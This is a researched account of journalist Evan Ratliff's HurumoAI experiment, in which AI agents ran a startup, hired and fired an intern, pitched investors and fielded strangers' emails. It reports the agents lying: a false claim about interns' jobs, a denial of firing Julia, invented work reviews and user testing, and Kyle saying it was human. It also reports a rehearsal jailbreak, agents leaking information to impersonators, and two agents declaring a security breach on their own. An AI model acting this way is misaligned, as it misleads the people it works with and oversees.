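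For the interviews, Bohacek connected Jennifer to Tavus, a service that gives an agent a moving face and lets it see the person on the call. In a rehearsal, Ratliff got Jennifer to disregard its instructions and act as a chief executive offering him $200,000 a year, and then to sing pop lyrics. No real candidate tried anything like this. Jennifer mistook one person's greeting for a goodbye and ended the interview, and it never learned to hang up. About six candidates completed the conversation, and they treated Jennifer much as they would a human interviewer. Jennifer falsely told one of them that several interns had gone on to full-time jobs.

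Ratliff picked Julia, a recent graduate who seemed comfortable with AI and curious about it. She asked whether the team included any other humans. Jennifer said it did but would not elaborate. In fact, Julia would work only with agents, while Ratliff stayed out of sight.

### Two short spells of work

Julia started in early October on a one-month contract for 20 hours a week, at the top of the advertised pay range. Julia was to write a social media plan for the company and Sloth Surf, get approval from Megan, her supervisor, and start posting. Ratliff intended to leave them alone for the month.

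Shell Game's *Welcome Aboard* (2026) recounts Julia's internship. Her first call with Megan went well for 15 minutes, until Megan hung up early. Julia called back immediately, but Megan's memory had not yet updated, and Megan asked whether she had any ideas for social media. Over the next two weeks, Julia wrote twice to say she had sent samples of her work, but Ratliff searched the agents' inboxes and found nothing. Julia also missed two scheduled calls, and said after the first that she'd had a pet emergency. Ratliff decided to end the internship, and Megan fired her by voicemail.

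Ratliff forgot to close Julia's Slack account. Two weeks later Megan messaged her about a public holiday that had already passed and a meeting the next day. "You randomly fired me," Julia replied. Megan denied it until Julia sent a screenshot of the voicemail. Ratliff then shut off Megan's automatic replies and dictated the gist of what it should say. Julia complained that she had never received usable materials, and the two sides agreed on three more weeks. Megan told Jennifer that Julia had shown it her work and that the work was quite good, although Julia had shown it nothing.

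The second attempt produced more. Julia told Ash she didn't see why anyone would open Sloth Surf instead of TikTok, and that the site felt gimmicky. She suggested a sloth mascot and a focus on mental health. She also asked about a full-time job and whether she was just training an AI that would replace her. Her plan of about 400 words proposed short comic videos on TikTok and product updates on LinkedIn. When she checked that it had arrived, Megan repeatedly told her it hadn't, though it was in the inbox. Jennifer flooded her with greetings, and when she complained about bots in the company channel, Tyler answered that it was "a real person", all within 11 minutes.

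Megan approved the plan, but Julia soon dropped the videos, saying she lacked material and guidance. She published two posts on LinkedIn. Her contract ended on 11 November. She cancelled a call about her future, then stopped answering the agents, and she didn't reply to Ratliff when he finally introduced himself.

She gave her only account in an interview with Kyle for *The Startup Chronicles*, recorded a few days before she left. She said the AI job interview was off-putting but also made her more comfortable, because a human might have judged her looks or voice. She called her first weeks messy, blamed her firing on miscommunication and disliked the lack of structure, but she found it easier to share ideas with agents than with human employers. She was speaking to her chief executive on the company's podcast while hoping for a longer contract, so she may have been kinder than she would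 have been elsewhere.

The internship is also a poor test of whether agents can manage a person, because Ratliff kept managing Julia through Megan. Julia complained that one of Megan's emails was almost passive-aggressive, but Ratliff had told Megan to write it.

### Bohacek's diagnosis

Bohacek thought Julia had been "just playing us". In the last episode of Shell Game, he says that people his age know what these models are bad at, and that she probably used this to trick them. He presents this as a guess and says it is hard to know anyone's intentions. The samples never arrived, which supports his guess. But Ratliff found that some of the company's emails to Julia had gone to an address that did not exist, and she eventually delivered a plan. Her repeated requests for a permanent job also make a scheme to collect a few weeks' pay seem less likely.

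His account of the agents' weaknesses does not depend on her motives. First, he said, the models have no sense of time and struggle even with simple descriptions such as "the day before that". Megan's late holiday notice and Kyle's Sunday-night interview are consistent with this.

The agents also don't learn from experience, because nothing that happens to them changes the underlying model. Ratliff compares their memory documents to a journal that someone who can't form memories has to leaf through before every conversation. Ash could apologise at length for inventing user testing and be just as likely to invent something on the next call, unless the model happened to find and follow the right entry in its memory document.

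Lastly, Bohacek said that a model readily takes on a persona and makes up stories to fit it, but that it is unclear whether it has any sense of self underneath. Kyle told the job applicant that she would be speaking to a human, yet when Walden addressed it as an AI, it agreed and explained that it hiked only metaphorically. Ratliff's prompt for Kyle did not specify whether it was a human or an AI. Specifying that it was an AI might have prevented the lie to the applicant, though his other instructions about sticking to the facts had not been very effective.

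## The public launch and what Ratliff concluded

HurumoAI released a public beta of Sloth Surf on 30 October 2025. Its press release called HurumoAI "the world's first AI-cofounded and led company" and listed Megan as the press contact. To celebrate, Ratliff put the agents in a scripted meeting and told them to party. Tyler proposed splitting into teams of five for a dance-off, though the company had only five agents, and then suggested that everyone livestream the product. The next morning, Kyle recommended water, a workout and strong coffee as hangover remedies.

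Ratliff soon told Ash that the beta had a couple of hundred users. By mid-November it had 2,000. In the last episode of Shell Game's second season, Bohacek jokingly calls this "four thousand percent growth" and says it is the sort of maths people use in pitch decks. The actual growth was about 900 per cent.

Much of the increase probably came from the podcast, whose first episode appeared on 12 November. *The Startup Chronicles*, Kyle and Megan's show, had been getting dozens of downloads and reached 5,000 after a month. Few startups have a popular series about themselves to advertise their product, so the numbers are weak evidence of how Sloth Surf would have done without one.

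The agents did not know about *Shell Game* until the day it launched, when Ratliff phoned to tell them he had been recording everything. Megan said it felt like "a trust thing". Ash asked whether Kyle and Megan had approved it, and Kyle congratulated Ratliff. Ratliff briefly felt guilty, though he thinks agents can only act hurt. He was also surprised that Megan, a co-founder that had spent the summer flattering him, was now scolding him. He often switched the agents between models, so the new tone may have come from a different model as much as from anything in Megan's memory.

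### Kyle looks for investors

Ratliff wanted outside money to speed up Sloth Surf's growth, and he hoped a company led by AI agents would catch investors' attention. Kyle searched the web for venture capitalists who had backed AI companies, listed more than 100 of them in a spreadsheet and emailed them. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that Kyle could do this sort of job in about 15 minutes from a single instruction, although some of the addresses were wrong.

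The few investors who replied gave ordinary reasons for saying no. One only backed companies with a crypto component. Another wanted to see revenue, and HurumoAI had none. A couple of prominent investors asked for the pitch deck. One of them, who had turned down Ratliff's previous startup in person fifteen years earlier, also turned down HurumoAI.

Ratliff then had Kyle sign up for an investor's open office hours, where founders could get 15 minutes on video. Kyle started pitching without any small talk. When the investor asked whether the founder was on the call, the right answer was yes, since Kyle was a co-founder, but Kyle replied that the image appeared to be completely black. Ratliff had connected Kyle's avatar to Zoom through a virtual camera, which left the agent with a blank screen, and Kyle seems to have thought the investor was asking what it could see. The investor left after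 saying that he had made time to speak to a founder and found it "a bit disrespectful" that an AI had come instead.

The second call was with an investor in New York who had contacted the company herself. Kyle told her it was in its Bay Area office, which had a cool lamp it had picked up in Argentina. She said the video looked like AI videos she had seen and asked whether Kyle was AI. Kyle said "Absolutely" and went back to the pitch. She hung up soon after. Kyle later mentioned the same lamp when Rana el Kaliouby interviewed it for her podcast, *Pioneers of AI*.

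By spring 2026 HurumoAI had still raised no money. Both investors who met Kyle on video left after realising it was an AI, and the first gave that as his reason. But the lack of funding doesn't show that investors will refuse a company because agents run it, since a free app that began partly as a joke might have struggled with a human chief executive too.

### Crivello meets one of his own agents

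Kyle then received an email from Flo Crivello, the chief executive of Lindy, asking for feedback from "one of our top users". By then, HurumoAI was paying Lindy nearly $1,000 a month, and Kyle was the named contact on the account. Ratliff prepared the agent to discuss the company's experience with the platform in detail.

Crivello was appalled that "you sent an AI to this meeting". He said he felt insulted and carried his laptop around Lindy's San Francisco office to show Kyle to his staff. When someone asked what the product was, Kyle began describing Sloth Surf, but by then the screen was blank. Ratliff remarks that the people who release agents into the world often seem the most offended when they meet one.

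In mid-November, after reading about HurumoAI, Crivello wrote directly to Ratliff. He found the runaway chat about the offsite hilarious and offered to refund the credits, but Ratliff declined. On a video call, Ratliff asked why he wouldn't talk to Kyle. Crivello said he had wanted to speak to a user and had taken Kyle for a generic bot with no insights. Ratliff pointed out that Kyle was built on Lindy, which made it "the ultimate user", and Crivello conceded that the joke was on him.

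Crivello, who had a product to sell, said that replacing employees with agents was exactly what he was aiming for, but that an agent was not yet ready to run an entire company. He expected it to be ready in a year, or maybe three, which means between November 2026 and November 2028. He said a manager will give an agent broad instructions, as with a human employee, and the agent will ask for help when it meets something new and remember the answer. Remembering answers in this way is the continuous learning that Bohacek said the models lacked, so the forecast depends on someone solving that problem.

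Crivello did have some evidence that agents could show initiative. When someone arrived for a meeting, found the door closed and emailed him, his scheduling agent texted him about it without being told to. He saw no reason for humans to work at all in the long term, and considered that "the point" of the technology. He hoped society would adapt surprisingly smoothly, but admitted he could be wrong.

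### Strangers write to the agents

The company's website listed email addresses for Kyle, Megan and Ash, and hundreds of people wrote to them once the podcast was out. Shell Game's bonus episode *Kyle vs. the World* (2026) collects some of the exchanges. People asked Kyle for jobs and startup advice, criticised its leadership and invited it to play pickleball, and it answered most of them.

By this time the agents usually recognized attempts to make them disregard their instructions, but people could still fool them by pretending to know them. Kyle told one correspondent that it couldn't believe they hadn't been arrested over an incident with a shopping cart. It assured someone posing as its mother that it was taking care of itself, and signed off "Love you". Ratliff told Masters of Scale that an agent that believed it was close to someone would reveal company information it was supposed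 to keep private. He attributes this to the assistant underneath the persona, which tries to help whoever is writing unless its prompt forbids it.

Kyle also accepted a video call from a service selling investor leads, which turned out to send bulk AI emails much as Kyle had been doing. Kyle also joined a webinar about AI and social media on its own, and kept commenting aloud even though the host had muted everyone.

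Mat Honan, the editor in chief of *MIT Technology Review* and an old friend of Ratliff's, tested the agents harder. He approached Kyle about a job, then suggested buying the company and asked Kyle to keep some information from Ratliff. Kyle rightly refused and reported the request to Ratliff. Honan also sent Megan a bogus legal threat on behalf of "Costa Rica Sloth Surfing Experiences, Inc". The agents mistook this obvious prank for a legal emergency. Megan didn't reply but alerted Kyle, who told the team to preserve every message and said it would contact a lawyer that day, but never did.

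While using ChatGPT's agent in a web browser to help with the prank, Honan was surprised to find that it could read his Outlook email and draft a message to Megan from his account. It requested confirmation before sending anything, but he hadn't meant to give it access to his inbox.

Kyle's LinkedIn posts brought it more than 300 connections. Ratliff told Scientific American that it imitated startup influencers very well, though one post began by calling hiring easy and another by calling it hard. LinkedIn's marketing department invited Ratliff and Kyle to speak, and more than 500 employees attended the video talk. LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day. Ratliff, who also wrote about the ban in Wired's *My AI Agent 'Cofounder' Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*, says the company objected to "inauthentic engagement", but he doubted that much of the site's engagement was authentic in the first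 place.

### Ratliff hands over his own job

In early December 2025 Ratliff read that a startup called the General Intelligence Company of New York had raised $8.7 million to build the infrastructure for one-person, billion-dollar companies. The company said in its announcement that AI still couldn't run a business, and that in 2026 it planned to be the first to demonstrate a software company run entirely by agents.

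Ratliff had reached a fairly calm working relationship with his agents, but wasn't sure he wanted to continue. The meetings, marketing plans and user complaints reminded him why he had disliked running a company. So he had the AI clone of himself from the first season phone Kyle and announce that it was stepping in for the real Evan, which made HurumoAI an all-AI company. Kyle said they were "living our pitch deck now", then admitted the moment was bittersweet. The clone said it felt much the same and asked how the investor talks were going.

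Ratliff does not seem to have handed over much. In February 2026 he told Clearer Thinking that he was still adjusting the agents' prompts and models himself, and that his clone now mostly talked to scammers on a phone line he kept for that purpose.

In January Ratliff finally went on the offsite. He asked the agents on Slack for their favourite trails, and this time they each answered and the conversation stopped. They recommended a loop on Mount Tamalpais that they said would take two hours, but it took Ratliff and Bohacek about four. During the walk, Bohacek suggested that agents might make it possible to start a hundred companies like HurumoAI, most of which would fail, until one caught on. The two men had hoped to decide whether HurumoAI had a future, but came back without an answer.

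### What the agents cost and saved

Ratliff concluded that HurumoAI was probably no more efficient than it would have been with human founders. He and the agents had exchanged thousands of emails, and he had to keep removing falsehoods from their memories. He felt he had often just replaced one kind of work with another.

The agents were much cheaper than human staff. Lindy charged nearly $1,000 a month for all five, although the company also paid for other services. Julia's part-time internship, at $25 an hour for 20 hours a week, would have cost about $2,000 over four weeks. But the agents did less than people would have, and neither figure includes the time Ratliff and Bohacek spent building and correcting them.

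Lindy sent customers its own estimate of the time it saved them. In one weekly email, it put the saving for Ratliff's team at 21 hours and 40 minutes across 326 tasks, or almost exactly four minutes a task. At HurumoAI's rate of spending, each hour saved would have cost less than $11. Ratliff thought the method "a little debatable". An agent saves four minutes on a task only if a person would otherwise have spent four minutes on it, and these agents had replied to spam and to each other. Such a total also doesn't subtract the time someone spends checking the results.

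The time saved depended heavily on the task. A person would have taken far longer to produce Kyle's list of investors. But when Ratliff tried to have the agents sort suggestions from Sloth Surf's users, it took him longer than doing it himself, because an agent that could act on a suggestion would do so without considering whether it was a good idea.

Judgement was also the problem when the agents acted on their own. Ratliff told Masters of Scale that he once logged into Megan's email from his phone, which set off a security alert. Megan contacted Kyle unprompted, which impressed Ratliff until the two agents declared a security breach and began telling everyone to change their passwords. A human colleague would probably have asked first whether anyone was trying to log in.

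### Pointless work

While building the company, Ratliff kept returning to the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". Graeber used the term for a job so pointless, unnecessary or pernicious that even the person doing it can't justify its existence. A hard or badly paid job that people need, such as driving a bus, doesn't count. He suggested, based on surveys in which people described their own work, that a third or even half of all jobs might qualify, especially white-collar ones.

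Graeber was partly trying to explain why a prediction by the economist John Maynard Keynes had failed. In the 1930s, Keynes expected technology to cut the working week to 15 hours within a century. Graeber thought machines had eliminated many of the jobs of Keynes's day, but that society had invented pointless ones to replace them, in response to political demands for more jobs and cultural pressure to tie self-worth to employment.

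Ratliff found that AI agents were "unbelievable at bullshit jobs", partly because they don't care whether the work is pointless. The comparison fits their tasks, such as the 150 messages about a hike, which looked like office work and produced nothing. Strictly speaking, though, an agent can't have a bullshit job, because Graeber's definition depends on what the worker believes about the job.

What this means for human workers is less clear. Agents might take over the pointless tasks and leave people with the meaningful ones, or people might end up with new jobs cleaning up after agents, as Ratliff largely did. He thinks Graeber, who died in 2020, might have welcomed AI if it freed people from work, because Graeber favoured a basic income. But his theory also predicts that society will invent another job for every one that AI takes.

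Ratliff doesn't claim to know which will happen, and distrusts people who do. He cites an MIT study from August 2025 that found a return on only 5 per cent of corporate AI projects, and a University of Pennsylvania study two months later that found 75 per cent of companies were getting one. He calls these conclusions nearly opposite, but they conflict less than that suggests, because the first study counts projects and the second counts companies, and a company can profit from one project after several fail.

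He was more definite in his 2026 interviews about how companies should use agents. He told Masters of Scale that agents should supply skills to people who already have experience and judgement, not work as employees themselves. He also recommended making them as unlike people as possible, with names such as "Bot one", because saying that a bot messed up is very different from saying that John lied about his spreadsheet. Véliz had told him something similar before he built most of the company. He expected "epic disasters" at businesses that gave agents too much autonomy.

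In UX Magazine's *The Confabulation Machine*, Ratliff rejected the argument that AI can replace a person because it can perform one of that person's skills. He told Scientific American that agents were easier to manage than people because he didn't have to care how he treated them. But he said this wasn't healthy, and that it was a lonely way to run a business.

In February 2026, Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that he still thought a one-person unicorn might be only months away if someone had the right idea. But he questioned why anyone would treat such a company as a milestone, and he worried about the power of the few firms whose models all the others depend on.

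### Reception and what came next

Critics mostly liked the podcast. Podnews lists *The Atlantic*, *The Guardian* and *The Economist* among the publications that have named *Shell Game* one of the best shows of a year, though they were praising the series as a whole. McGregor (2026) announced in *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards* that *Shell Game* had won the prize for AI reporting by a micro newsroom. According to Aspen Digital (2026), a partner in the award, the category recognises work that describes AI technologies clearly and accurately.

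The company itself was less well received. According to one headline, it had descended into chaos, and some listeners wrote to Kyle about its environmental impact. Kendra Pierre-Louis, who interviewed Ratliff for Scientific American, objected to the idea behind Sloth Surf. She had once read a book about cod, and a single sentence about Basque boats fishing off Canada before Europeans colonised it had led her to explore Canadian history in depth. She thought an AI summary would have left that sentence out as unimportant. Ratliff agreed, and said he didn't use AI day to day outside the show.

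By February 2026 Ratliff thought the system he and Bohacek had built was almost obsolete. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, told him that coding agents had changed completely in the previous three months. The day before, between other tasks, Greenberg had used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a program that read each incoming email and worked out how he knew the sender. He hadn't looked at any of the code. Ratliff agreed about coding, where results are easy to test, but had seen no comparable leap in agents used as employees. His own agents mostly ran on the latest version of Claude by then and still had no sense of time. More time to think might have helped, but an agent can't spend 20 minutes on every remark in a conversation. Both men were judging the models of early 2026, so their comparison doesn't show how well the models available at the end of the year would do the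 same jobs.

Ratliff also urged caution about similar experiments, including one in which Anthropic had a model run a vending machine. He said small changes to a prompt can greatly alter an agent's behaviour, so without the full prompt outsiders can't tell how much of a strange result is "a stage play". The same caution applies to HurumoAI, since listeners know Kyle's original prompt mainly from Ratliff's recollections.

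HurumoAI was still operating in spring 2026, with what Ratliff called a decent number of users and no investors. He then made a third season of *Shell Game*, three episodes about the flood of AI-generated content. He was still discussing the company that November, when Moore (2026) interviewed him for the Arkansas public radio station KUAF in *'Shell Game' host Evan Ratliff on what AI means for human storytelling*.
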